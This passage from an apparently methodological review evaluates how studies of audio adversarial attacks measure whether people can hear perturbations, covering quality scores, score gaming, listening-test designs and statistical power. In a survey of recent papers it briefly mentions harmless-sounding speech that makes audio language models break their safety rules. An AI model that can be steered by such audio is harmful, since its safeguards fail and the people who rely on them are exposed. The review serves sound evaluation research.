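NISQA did very well on noise and poorly on changed pitch or rhythm. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because its training data contained noise and environmental sound but not altered voices. NISQA's correlation over all clips, 0.24, is lower than for any single carrier, which suggests that the same NISQA value corresponds to different ratings depending on the carrier. A study that uses NISQA to compare a noise attack with a pitch attack could therefore rank them wrongly, even if the score works reasonably well within each group.

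Size measures sometimes did better than quality scores. When the researchers compared only the order of the noise clips, the L2 norm had a correlation of −0.93, stronger than NISQA at 0.84 or the study's own score at 0.79. This supports using norms to compare perturbations of the same kind.

For the noise clips, the correlation of only 0.25 between signal-to-noise ratio and ratings is surprisingly low, because the clips covered a range of 30 dB and their average ratings rose steadily with the ratio. Differences between the original recordings might explain part of this. The overall correlation of 0.04 is weak evidence by itself that the ratio is useless.

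The bigger problem is that listeners judged whether the speakers sounded alike, not whether they could hear a change. A barking dog does not alter the speaker's voice, as a large shift in pitch does, so a listener could hear the dog clearly and still give a 7. This may partly explain why environmental sounds received the best ratings overall. The ratings are more useful for judging an attack on speaker recognition, where the voice matters, than for supporting a claim that nobody would notice anything.

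### The study's own score and its ratio

Duan and colleagues' score is a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees to predict a rating from features of the sound. They trained it on their own speech samples and do not report testing the correlation of 0.93 on separate clips. A random forest can fit its training data very closely, so this figure probably overstates how well the score predicts ratings of new clips. The comparison with NISQA also favours their score, because NISQA was not trained on these samples.

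The paper partly tests the score on new material. Another 45 volunteers rated clips from three attacks, and the researchers compared their average ratings with the predicted averages. When the original and imitated speakers were the same gender, the predicted averages were 4.77, 4.51 and 2.75, and the listeners' averages were 5.39, 4.61 and 3.62. The score ranked the attacks correctly but underestimated all three ratings, by 0.10 to 0.87 points. We can't tell from three averages whether it ranks individual clips correctly.

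The researchers also combined this score with transferability, meaning how well audio made to fool one model also fools another. They measured transferability by the match rate, the share of altered clips that cause both models to give the same wrong answer. Their transferability-perception ratio is

ratio = match rate / (8 − predicted rating)

The denominator is 8 minus the predicted rating, so it runs from 1 for the best rating, 7, to 7 for the worst rating, 1, and is never zero. For example, a match rate of 0.24 and a predicted rating of 5 give a ratio of 0.24/(8 − 5), or 0.08. A higher ratio is meant to show that an attack transfers well relative to the perceptual quality lost.

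Very different attacks can have the same ratio. An attack that rarely works but leaves the voice unchanged, with a match rate of 0.10 and a perfect rating of 7, has a ratio of 0.10. So does an attack that usually works but changes the voice badly, with a match rate of 0.60 and a rating of 2. The ratio also depends unevenly on the rating. A fall from 7 to 6 halves it, while a fall from 2 to 1 reduces it by only a seventh. Reporting the match rate and the rating separately would be more informative.

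For environmental sounds, the match rates averaged between 0.23 and 0.27, and the ratio was 0.25 when the attacker had eight seconds of the target's speech. If both figures describe the same clips, the predicted ratings must have been close to the maximum of 7. Yet the finished attack, which used environmental sounds with altered pitch at a higher energy limit, had average predicted ratings of only about 4 to 5. These differences in method may explain the gap, but a high ratio in the first experiment is still weak evidence of how the final clips sound.

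### Where PESQ has agreed with listeners

Duan and colleagues did not test PESQ, but other studies have found that it agrees fairly well with listeners' ratings. Huang and Toda asked 14 people to rate the quality of 80 speech clips on a five-point scale. The clips included untouched recordings, recordings with random noise and recordings altered to lower their UTMOS score. PESQ's correlation with the ratings was 0.90 for individual clips and 0.96 for the averages of the eight groups of clips. UTMOS's correlation, calculated from the published group averages, was only about 0.68, but the comparison is unfair to UTMOS because the researchers designed most of the clips to mislead it.

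These conditions favoured PESQ. Quality varied widely, with group averages from about 2 to 4.5, and large differences are easier to rank than small ones. The conditions also suited PESQ because the listeners were judging quality, which it is designed to estimate. The study does not show that PESQ can distinguish a barely audible perturbation from an inaudible one.

Agreement was weaker for sound that had passed through a room. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it with microphones, using 109 combinations of equipment. At least four listeners rated genuine speech from each combination. The correlation between PESQ and these ratings was 0.68, so PESQ accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the ratings. Some of the remaining variation may be random, because so few listeners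 rated each combination. None of this speech was adversarial, but the result suggests caution about using PESQ for attacks over the air.

### A larger test with music

Music is a harder case for scores designed for speech. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) collected judgements from 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a musical background. They made 18,000 pairs of original and altered ten-second clips, using several kinds of noise, changes in pitch or speed, and a reduced difference between loud and quiet passages. At least five people rated the similarity of each pair. In a second experiment, volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one that sounded more like the original.

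Existing measures matched the ratings poorly, with rank correlations from 0.18 for signal-to-noise ratio to 0.35 for a distance based on MERT, a neural network trained on music. Correlations with the forced choices were somewhat higher, but the highest was only 0.44. PEMO-Q, which uses a model of hearing, reached 0.31, so including psychoacoustics was not enough to make a measure reliable. Three scores designed for speech reached 0.21 to 0.27.

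The researchers then trained their own model, which reached 0.65 on the 20% of the data they had set aside. This is lower than the 0.93 in Duan and colleagues' study but more credible as an estimate for new clips. Some doubt remains because the paper does not specify whether altered versions of the same track could appear in both the training and test data. The researchers also trained the model using the type and strength of each change, which an evaluator would not normally know for an unknown attack. The changes only simulated attacks, so the model's accuracy on real adversarial music is uncertain.

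### Different scores for the same files

Nafez and colleagues scored about four hours of altered Polish speech with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB. The intelligibility score, STOI, was 0.97 out of 1, which they interpret as near-perfect. The quality score, PESQ, was 3.0 out of 4.5, or fair to good. They attribute the lower PESQ result mainly to a steady hiss in the silences between words, which they accept listeners might faintly hear.

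Both scores can be right, because STOI measures intelligibility and gives almost no indication of whether a perturbation is noticeable. The same audio would have looked nearly flawless in a study that reported only STOI.

Scores that are supposed to measure the same thing can also rank recordings in opposite orders. In Huang and Toda's listening test, recordings with random noise averaged 2.51 on UTMOS and 1.32 on PESQ, while one group of recordings altered through an audio codec, a program that compresses sound, averaged 1.36 on UTMOS and 3.21 on PESQ. Listeners rated the noisy recordings 2.01 and the altered ones 3.11, the same order as PESQ.

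### How attackers can game a score

A score becomes less trustworthy once someone uses it to design the audio. In the 2025 denoising study, neural scores such as NISQA and DNSMOS worked reasonably well for checking finished clips but badly as targets for optimisation. Optimising for these scores produced sounds that misled the scoring network without making the speech unintelligible.

Huang and Toda exploited this weakness by degrading good recordings while keeping the UTMOS score high, and all three methods they tried succeeded. The evidence that these clips sounded bad comes from PESQ and the researchers' own listening, because their listening test covered only the opposite attack. In that attack, they tried to lower the score while preserving quality. They never fully succeeded, since listeners rated all the altered groups below the originals.

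Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, compared four neural scores under the same attack. The attacker had access only to the score and used a perturbation of fixed size to try to raise it. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one of four other measures, such as intelligibility or word error rate, worsened by a set margin. Over 500 recordings and five separately trained attackers, the attack's average success rate was 0.90 for NISQA, 0.21 for SSL-MOS, 0.14 for DNSMOS and 0.06 for UTMOS. NISQA rose by an average of 0.95 points, enough to turn a mediocre result into a good one.

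The study had no listening test, but the other measures showed only a slight loss of quality, so listeners might not have noticed it. Whether or not they did, a gain of almost a full point on NISQA without any real improvement is a serious error. The low figure for UTMOS is less reassuring because it applies to one mild attack that tried to raise the score, and Huang and Toda showed that UTMOS can stay high while quality falls. Alavi and Williamson also tried a stronger attack on SSL-MOS, which used access to the network's internals and succeeded on almost every recording.

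Their method includes a correction that would be useful in other studies. The attack passed the speech through an audio codec, which changed the scores even without a perturbation, so they compared each attacked clip with the same speech passed through the codec without the attack. Without this correction, the success rate would have been 0.18 instead of 0.14 for DNSMOS and 0.84 instead of 0.90 for NISQA. The equivalent in an over-the-air test is to play and record the original through the same equipment as the altered version, so that the effects of the loudspeaker and the room are not mistaken for effects of the perturbation.

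Older scores can also become misleading when a system is optimised for them. Alavi and Williamson cite a 2024 study in which a speech enhancement program tuned to maximise PESQ scored a very high 3.82 but did very poorly with listeners. Masking models have the same weakness, because a perturbation designed to stay below a model's threshold will pass a check against that threshold whether or not people can hear it. Duan and colleagues used their own score to design their attack and then to compare it with rival attacks, which gave theirs an advantage. The ratings from their 45 additional volunteers are therefore better evidence than the predicted scores that the attack's clips preserved the speaker's voice.

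## Listening tests

Listening tests show directly what people notice, which size measures and quality scores can only approximate. The results of these tests depend on the question listeners are asked as well as on the sound.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What the listener hears | What the listener answers | Claim the test bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX | The original and the altered version, then one of them again | Which one was repeated? | People cannot tell the two apart |
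| Two-alternative choice | The original and the altered version | Which is the original? | People cannot tell the two apart |
| Same or different | Two clips, sometimes identical | Are they identical? | People cannot tell the two apart |
| Question about one clip | One clip | Is there any noise, or anything odd? | People do not find the clip suspicious |
| Mean opinion score | One clip, or a clip and its original | A rating, often from 1 to 5 | The clip sounds good or natural |
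| MUSHRA | The original and several versions of it | A rating from 0 to 100 for each | The loss of quality is moderate or large |
| Transcription | One clip | What words are there? | People hear no command, or still hear the original words |

In an ABX test, listeners only have to match sounds, so they don't need to know what an attack sounds like. Identifying which of two clips is the original is harder. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, listeners never called the original and an unmasked adversarial version identical, but 20% of the time they picked the wrong one as the original, so a wrong choice doesn't prove that the listener heard no difference. ABX can also test ultrasonic commands if listeners compare the command with silence.

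Liu and colleagues added a choice between two altered clips to their music study to reduce the effect of bias in the ratings.

Mean opinion scores are common but are a weak measure of detection. For *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), 20 volunteers compared altered clips with the originals and separately rated audio quality, whether the words were the same and whether the voice was the same. Separate ratings are useful because a listener may hear a hiss and still give full marks for the words. But ratings have no equivalent of the 50% score expected from guessing in an ABX test, so an average of 4.2 out of 5 is hard to interpret unless the same listeners also rated untouched clips.

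### Why MUSHRA suits medium impairments

In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), the listener hears the labelled original and then rates several unlabelled versions. These include a hidden copy of the original, the clips under test and at least two anchors, which are deliberately degraded copies. One standard anchor lacks frequencies above 3,500 Hz, and the other lacks those above 7,000 Hz.

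ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out a procedure for rating audio with clearly audible faults, such as some internet streams. Scores should ideally range from 20 to 80. If most fall between 80 and 100, the results may be invalid, and ratings for a barely audible perturbation would mostly fall in that range.

In typical speech recordings, the 7,000 Hz anchor may sound almost the same as the original, because a file with 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. ITU's rules exclude listeners who rate this anchor above 90 on more than 15% of the clips, which could exclude people who were judging accurately. The rules make an exception for clips where more than a quarter of listeners rate the anchor above 90.

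The 2018 study of psychoacoustic hiding used MUSHRA, and according to Vadillo and Santana, its adversarial clips scored considerably lower than the originals. This is good evidence that listeners heard a difference. If the clips had scored high, that would have been much weaker evidence that listeners could not hear one.

### The ITU procedure for small impairments

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015) is the appropriate procedure for faults that are hard to hear. ITU lists both BS.1116 and the MUSHRA recommendation as in force.

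The listener can switch freely between three clips. A is always the original. B and C are the altered version and a hidden copy of the original, in random order. The listener grades both against A on a scale from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying). The researcher subtracts the hidden copy's grade from the altered clip's grade. If a listener's average difference is close to zero, they probably couldn't tell which clip was altered.

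BS.1116 requires expert listeners, who practise beforehand on the kinds of faults they will grade and can discuss them in small groups. Sessions last no more than 20 to 30 minutes, with about 10 to 15 trials, because tired listeners become less accurate. Data from 20 listeners are often enough when the test is tightly controlled, but a nearly inaudible fault requires more. The recordings must be "critical", meaning likely to expose the fault. For a hiss-like perturbation, these would probably be quiet clips and sentences with long pauses.

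Before accepting that listeners heard no difference between original and adversarial audio, researchers must show that the experiment could have revealed one. They can do this by mixing in control clips with faults that experts are known to hear but inexperienced listeners miss. If the panel catches these faults but not the perturbation, the finding of no difference is credible. If the panel misses the faults, it may have lacked skill, or the equipment or the room may have hidden the difference.

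BS.1116 is a demanding test of the strictest claim, that nobody can tell the recordings apart. It is less informative about weaker claims. If a trained expert detects a faint hiss after switching back and forth between recordings, that does not show that someone cooking dinner would notice it. The ITU cautions that the results are not primarily for extrapolation to the general public.

### Vadillo and Santana's experiment

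Vadillo and Santana tested whether listeners could hear perturbations that stayed within the usual limit of −32 dB. They recruited 18 people who had no part in the research, 12 men and 6 women. The recordings were the one-second spoken commands described earlier.

All the perturbations were universal, meaning that the same perturbation was added to every recording of a given word. The researchers first tried perturbations made for single recordings and judged these undoubtedly imperceptible. They chose universal ones because these need to be larger. The experiment can therefore show that the decibel limit sometimes fails, but not how often it fails for perturbations made for single recordings.

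The listening test used three groups of clips, divided by average level in the file: below 50 dB, 50 to 70 dB, and above 70 dB. The boundaries correspond to average magnitudes of about 316 and 3,162 on the whole-number scale for samples. Each group of clips had six listeners, who heard only clips from that group and completed six ABX trials each, for a total of 36 trials per group.

| Original clip | Correct ABX answers | 95% confidence interval |
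|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% (35 of 36) | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 91.7% (33 of 36) | 78% to 98% |
| Loud | 55.6% (20 of 36) | 38% to 72% |

Listeners were highly confident in more than 75% of their answers for quiet and medium clips. For loud clips, they reported low confidence in 75% of answers.

The effect of loudness probably reflects the size of the perturbation relative to the recorded sound. A universal perturbation is not scaled down for quiet recordings, so it is more prominent in them than under a loud word. This fits the study's decibel results, in which the perturbations were much larger relative to the background than to the speech.

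Vadillo and Santana also published sound samples, each with a value from the conventional measure and one from their own evaluation. A clip at −35 dB on the conventional measure is at −8 dB on theirs, while another at −30 dB is at −13 dB. The first clip therefore has the quieter perturbation on the conventional measure but the louder one on theirs.

Before the ABX trials, each listener heard 12 single clips, some altered and some not. After each one, they named the command and rated the clip from 1 (clearly perturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly free of any artificial perturbation). They named the right command in 94% of 216 cases, with nine errors on unaltered clips and four on altered ones, so the perturbations evidently did not stop people from understanding the words.

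The naturalness ratings were much less favourable to the attack. Listeners gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of the untouched clips and 33% of the altered ones. Among quiet clips, 86.9% of the altered versions got a 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the untouched ones, so people noticed the perturbations in quiet clips even without the original for comparison. Among loud clips, the altered versions got a 4 or 5 more often than the untouched ones.

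One weakness is that the two sets contained different mixtures of words. Listeners judged the word "down" 22 times in untouched clips and twice in altered ones, while they judged words outside the main list twice in untouched clips and 20 times in altered ones. Some of the overall gap in ratings may therefore come from the recordings themselves. The gap for quiet clips seems too large for this to be the main explanation, and the ABX trials avoid the problem because they compare two versions of the same recording.

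The journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022), is by the same researchers under their full surnames. They report an experiment with 36 people and again conclude that the conventional measures are unreliable. Vadillo said in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021) that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

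### Masked perturbations in two listening studies

Perturbations shaped by a hearing model should be harder to hear than universal ones. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed three who got obvious control questions wrong. Each person received 20 tasks from one of three experiments. The researchers asked participants to wear headphones and let them replay the clips, but did not tell them the study's purpose.

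In the first experiment, people heard one clip and said whether it had any background noise. They reported noise in 23% of the masked adversarial clips and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of the clips made with Carlini and Wagner's earlier method. In the second experiment, people were told that one of two clips was a modified version of the other. They correctly distinguished the original from the masked version 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the third, people called the original and the masked version identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file.

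*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports how 25 colleagues and friends answered similar questions. They rated 36% of the masked examples clean, compared with 82% of the originals. They called 44% of the masked examples identical to the original, compared with 90% of the pairs that were identical. When they had to pick the original, they were right 80% of the time.

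A rough correction for guesses and false alarms makes these answers easier to compare. Suppose that people hear the perturbation in a share *h* of trials, and otherwise answer as they would if there were none. Then

*h* = (observed rate − baseline rate) / (1 − baseline rate)

The observed rate is the share of "noisy", "different" or correct answers, and the baseline is the same share when there is no perturbation. For example, 24% of answers to Qin and colleagues' third question were "different", against a baseline of 15%, so *h* is (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 11%.

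| Question | *h* in Qin and colleagues | *h* in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Is this clip noisy or unclean? | 5% | 56% |
| Are these two clips different? | 11% | 51% |
| Which clip is the original? | 32% | 60% |

Qin and colleagues' phrase "effectively imperceptible" fits the answers to their first question well but fits the third row of the table badly, because people who knew that one clip had been modified seem to have heard something in about a third of trials. The correction behind that figure is crude, and the figure may be too low because people can hear a difference without knowing which clip is the original.

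The 2023 clips were more noticeable on every question, but this does not show that their hearing model was worse, because the studies attacked different recognisers and used different recordings and listeners. The 2023 results are also imprecise. Each person heard two clips of each kind, so the 36% is based on only 50 answers and has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 50%. The survey's audio player also showed a small picture of each waveform, which could have helped people spot a difference by eye.

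The 2023 study provides strong evidence against using signal-to-noise ratio to compare masked and unmasked perturbations. The ratio averaged 7 dB for the masked perturbations and 23 dB for the unmasked ones, so the masked ones were about 16 dB larger relative to the speech. Listeners still preferred the masked version, giving it an average rank of 1.18, compared with 2.58 for the unmasked version, when they ranked four attacks from best to worst.

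In both studies, listeners usually noticed masked audio that was also designed to work when played in a room. Qin and colleagues made versions that worked in simulated rooms, and people heard noise in 83% of them. In the 2023 study, listeners rated only 6% of the equivalent clips clean and never called one identical to its original.

Listeners in the 2023 test also transcribed a clip and noted any words in the background. Everyone transcribed the original sentence correctly, and nobody identified any part of the hidden phrase in a masked clip. But each person heard only one of five versions, so each version had about five listeners. Even if none of five people hears a command, the true share of listeners who would hear it could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

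### The 2025 study with audio experts

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* used a smaller but more skilled panel of 15 audio and multimedia researchers. Each completed 12 ABX trials with five-second clips, because a pilot suggested that ten seconds was too long for reliable comparison. Their average accuracy was 59%, which was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing (the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 47.8%). Accuracy varied substantially between participants and between clips.

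The ABX test used a stricter setting than the study's main experiments. Its clips had masking thresholds 16 dB below the hearing model's values, whereas the default reduction was 12 dB. The simulated over-the-air attacks used a looser limit of about 6 dB, and the researchers could hear slight crackling in them. The ABX result therefore doesn't establish that the perturbations were imperceptible in either of the other conditions.

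The test also included two attention checks, for which the researchers raised the thresholds by 16 dB instead of lowering them. These clips were so obviously degraded that they could identify participants who weren't listening, but not show whether the panel and its equipment were sensitive enough to detect a faint perturbation. The ITU's subtler control clips would have made the null finding more convincing.

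A separate transcription task measured the attack's effect on the denoising software. The experts could understand the altered speech reasonably well before denoising, but could make out almost nothing afterwards. This attack aimed to make the denoised speech unintelligible, so a low transcription score means it succeeded. For an attack meant to leave speech sounding normal, a low score for the original words may mean that the attack is easy to notice.

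### Why a failure to detect is not proof of inaudibility

Vadillo and Santana concluded that listeners could not distinguish the loud altered clips from the originals. Listeners were 55.6% accurate, but the 95% interval runs from 38% to 72%, which is too wide to support such a firm conclusion. If the true accuracy were 72%, correcting for guessing would imply that people heard a difference in 44% of trials.

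A listening test with 36 trials often misses real differences. To beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, listeners must get at least 24 trials right. If they hear the perturbation in a fifth of trials and guess on the rest, their true accuracy is 60%, and they have only about a one in four chance of reaching 24.

Very small listening tests can produce implausible patterns. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a paper on skipping some of the computation in speech synthesis, includes an ABX pilot with one listener and six trials per condition. Accuracy was 83% when the system deleted 30% of the material, 17% at 50%, 33% at 60% and 83% at 75%. Deleting more is unlikely to have made the change harder to hear and then easier again. The confidence interval for 83% runs from 44% to 97%, and the paper sensibly concludes that the pilot cannot establish a safe amount of deletion.

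To estimate accuracy within a margin of error *e*, researchers can calculate the number of independent trials *n* as

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the expected accuracy, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For accuracy near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the required number of trials is 0.9604 / 0.0025, or about 385.

Repeated trials by one person are not fully independent, because someone with sharp hearing will tend to do well on all of them. If each listener completes *m* trials and the correlation between answers from the same person is *r*, the required number of trials grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 trials per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the study needs about 750 trials, or 38 people. Reusing the same few clips adds further dependence that adding listeners does not remove.

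In the 2025 denoising study, 15 experts each judged the same 12 pairs of clips, and 59% of their 180 answers were correct. If the answers had been independent, that would have been significantly above chance, with a one-sided probability of about 0.01. Because the answers shared listeners and clips, the researchers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly redrew both at random. They acknowledge that less conservative tests might find a significant effect. The results suggest that some of these experts probably heard a difference in some of these clips, but the evidence about other listeners and other clips is inconclusive.

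*GhostWord* (2026), by contrast, collected many answers but understates what they show. Twenty people each heard 50 recordings in which one word had been altered, and tried to pick that word from three candidates or answered "none". They were right in 42.4% of 1,000 judgements, which the paper describes as only modestly above guessing. Random guessing would give 25% among all four answers, or 33% among the three words alone. With this many answers, the excess over guessing is probably real, even allowing for repeated answers by the same people. The score also understates detection, because a person may hear that something is wrong without being able to identify the altered word.

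### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to show that a perturbation is inaudible need an equivalence test, in which they start by assuming that listeners can hear a meaningful difference and have to rule this out. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that listeners are guessing and look for evidence against that.

The researcher chooses a margin before collecting any data. If the margin is 60%, the researcher can claim practical inaudibility only when the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for ABX accuracy is below 60%. If listeners are guessing, about 155 independent trials give an 80% chance of passing this test. A margin of 55% requires about 620 trials for the same chance.

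Neither of the two null findings above would pass with a margin of 60%. The upper limit is about 70% for Vadillo and Santana's loud clips. For the 2025 study, it is about 65% even if all 180 trials are treated as independent, and higher if they are not.

The choice of margin is a judgement about security as well as statistics. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to hearing a difference in about 20% of trials. If five people in a room each independently have a 20% chance of hearing the perturbation, there is a 67% chance that at least one does. The 67% figure is probably too high for everyday conditions, because people usually listen less carefully than they would in an ABX test, but it shows why a low average detection rate can matter.

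An average also hides differences between listeners. A panel accuracy of 59% could mean that everyone hears a difference in 18% of trials, or that 18% of people hear it every time and the rest never do. The second case would be much worse for an attacker. Twelve trials are enough to identify someone who is always right, since the chance of getting all 12 by guessing is 1 in 4,096. They are far too few to identify someone who hears the perturbation only occasionally. Researchers should therefore publish results for each listener and clip as well as the average.

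### Equipment, listeners and warnings

Headphones exclude much of the room's noise and echo, but according to the ITU, some faults are easier to hear over loudspeakers, so researchers should run a preliminary test to find out which device makes the faults they are studying easier to hear. In the 2023 study, 64% of participants used headphones and the rest used loudspeakers. Using both covers a wider range of everyday conditions, but averaging the results of the two groups can hide a perturbation that is obvious to one of them.

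In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026), 112 students listened over headphones or a loudspeaker and rated the audibility of noise on a scale from 1 to 7. They heard the complete altered recording, which is the right sound to test because the original audio may mask the perturbation. The volume stayed fixed within each session, which keeps one person's ratings comparable, but two people may have listened at different levels. BS.1116 avoids this by setting a reference level of 78 dB.

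BS.1116 also limits background noise to levels far below those of an ordinary office, a limit that online studies cannot enforce. In the 2023 study, 88% of participants described their surroundings as completely or mostly silent, but "mostly silent" could include a computer fan that covers a faint hiss. Background noise is appropriate if the claim is about a noisy place. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu and colleagues tested people during conversations with the assistant, indoors and outdoors. Their results are more relevant to ordinary use than those of an ABX test in a silent room, but they do not show what a careful listener could detect.

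Age matters mainly for high-frequency sounds. In the 2023 survey, 92% of participants were between 21 and 40, which makes the test stricter than one with older people. Qin and colleagues collected no personal information, so they could not report ages. Age is only a rough guide to hearing. ITU's MUSHRA procedure calls for listeners with normal hearing, and BS.1116 suggests hearing tests as one way to select a panel. The 2023 survey asked about age, English, equipment and noise, but not about hearing.

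A listener's first language matters more in transcription tests than in ABX tests, where listeners can match sounds without understanding them. Someone with limited English may miss a hidden English command that a native speaker would catch, which makes the attack seem better concealed. They may also miss ordinary words, which makes the audio seem more damaged. The 2025 study reduced this problem by using clips containing only the 2,000 most common English words. In the 2023 study, 92% of participants rated their understanding of spoken English as good or very good, though they were not necessarily native speakers.

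Finally, a warning changes what people listen for. In an ABX test, people know there may be a difference, so the test measures what they can hear when they try. *GhostPrefix* (2026) instead mixed adversarial sounds with traffic noise, alarms and door knocks, and told its 20 participants that all the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds. The participants then rated how natural and how unusual each clip was. This is a better test of whether a sound arouses suspicion, although asking how unusual a clip is also hints that some clips may be unusual.

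Other clips in the session can also affect people's answers. When Qin and colleagues repeated their first experiment with the more audible room versions, the share of untouched clips that people called noisy fell from 19% to 6%. The researchers attribute this to the contrast with obviously noisy examples. Every session should therefore include untouched clips, because a baseline from another experiment may be wrong. Unwarned listeners are also hard to reuse, because they know what to listen for once they have been asked about noise. A study that takes only one answer from each person would need about 385 people for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

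## Why studies report different perception measures

To support a claim that people won't notice an attack, researchers can measure the size of the change to the audio, use quality scores or run listening tests. Recent studies combine these methods in very different ways.

### Seven papers from 2025 and 2026

The table in this section compares seven papers chosen for variety. They cover several attacks, a defence and a privacy tool, and they include music as well as speech. The table cannot show how common any practice is, because the selection is neither complete nor random.

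Makarov and colleagues attacked software that removes noise from speech, and Nafez and colleagues tested a defence for speech recognisers. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single perturbation against both speech and speaker recognition. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) alters speech to protect private calls from automatic transcription. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses altered speech and generated music to make translation systems produce insults. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes harmless-sounding speech that makes audio language models break their safety rules. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) adds a spoken wrong answer to video soundtracks.

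| Study | Kind of sound | Size measures | Quality scores | Listening test | Listeners | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makarov and colleagues | Noisy speech with a perturbation | L2 limit, signal-to-noise ratio | POLQA, ESTOI (a version of STOI) | None | – | – |
| Nafez and colleagues | Speech with a perturbation | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB | STOI, PESQ | None | – | – |
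| Sun and colleagues | Speech with a perturbation | L-infinity limit, signal-to-noise ratio | NISQA | None | – | – |
| Jin and colleagues | Speech rebuilt by a neural network | None | NISQA | Rating from 1 to 5 | 49 | How good is the quality? |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Altered speech, generated music | Perturbation limit (speech only) | PESQ, speaker similarity (speech only) | Rating | 20 | How good is the quality? |
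| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | Altered speech | Perturbation limit | STOI | Yes or no | 6 | Does this sound like a given sentence? |
| Chen and Ghadiyaram | Voice added to a video | Level relative to the soundtrack | None | Detection and understanding | 16 | Did you notice the voice, and did you understand it? |

### Different claims

Studies use different measures partly because they make different claims. Chen and Ghadiyaram do not require the added voice to be inaudible, so an ABX test would have been of little use to them. They played the voice at seven volumes and asked whether people noticed and understood it. At a volume setting of 0.05, listeners missed it in 77.3% of ratings. At a setting of 2, the default for the main experiments, listeners always noticed it.

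The attack was also much weaker at the lower volume. One model chose the attacker's answer 18.3% of the time with the voice muted, 21.9% at the 0.05 setting and 54.7% at 2. Most listeners missed the voice at 0.05, but it raised the rate by only about a tenth as much as the voice at 2 did. Readers can see this trade-off because the study measured listeners and the model at the same volumes.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* claims that the altered speech keeps its original content, so listeners heard a clip and said whether it sounded like "How's the weather today?" This question fits the claim, but it also tells listeners the original phrase, so someone might say yes to a distorted clip that they could not have transcribed.

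Results for the same audio can vary with what listeners are asked. In 2019, Qin and colleagues tested masked clips designed to work when played in a room. People heard noise in 83% of single clips, picked out the original in 89% of pairs and called the two versions different in 71%. The 2022 survey by Lan and colleagues records only whether a paper includes a user study, which hides differences between tests. *GhostWord* and *GhostPrefix* each report signal-to-noise ratio and a test with 20 listeners, but the *GhostPrefix* listeners judged naturalness, while the *GhostWord* listeners looked for an altered word. The *GhostWord* listeners also rated that word clear or understandable in 94.7% of answers, which shows that it was still intelligible but not that the change went unnoticed.

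### Different kinds of sound

Jin and colleagues left out signal-to-noise ratio for a good reason. Their system encodes the speech, alters the code and generates a new waveform instead of adding noise to the recording, so the ratio would be as misleading as it is for changes in pitch or rhythm.

Liu, Wu and colleagues could not use PESQ for their generated music, because there was no original to compare it with. Instead, they asked people to rate both the music and white noise of equal energy. They take the music's high ratings as evidence that it is imperceptible, but people can hear music, and sounding better than white noise is a low standard. Comparing it with music from the same generator without the attack would have shown whether the attack made the music sound odd.

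*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that regenerates the waveform. The paper supports its claim that the changes are imperceptible partly with a correlation of 0.97 between the mel spectrograms of an original and its altered version. A mel spectrogram shows the strength of each frequency over time on the mel scale. The correlation comes from one example, and sounds with similar mel spectrograms can still sound different to people.

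### Limits presented as results

Researchers often limit some measure of a perturbation, such as its signal-to-noise ratio, and then report the same measure as evidence about perception. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports a nearly constant signal-to-noise ratio, which confirms that the program stayed within its 20 dB limit but does not measure what people heard.

Limits are still useful for fair comparisons. For example, Nafez and colleagues ran eight attacks against their defence at the same 27 dB limit, and also tested it at limits from 17 to 37 dB. Their description of 27 dB as "nearly imperceptible" is a separate claim that needs evidence from listeners.

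### Cost and habit

Listening tests take time and money, which probably explains why some papers don't include them. Jin and colleagues obtained ethics approval, recruited 53 people and excluded four who gave every clip the same score. They paid $1 per question, or about $1,200 for 49 people rating 25 clips each. An earlier study, *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), paid $2.50 for a task of about 25 minutes. At these rates, ethics review and recruitment are probably bigger obstacles than the payments, especially if researchers have to repeat the test whenever they change the attack.

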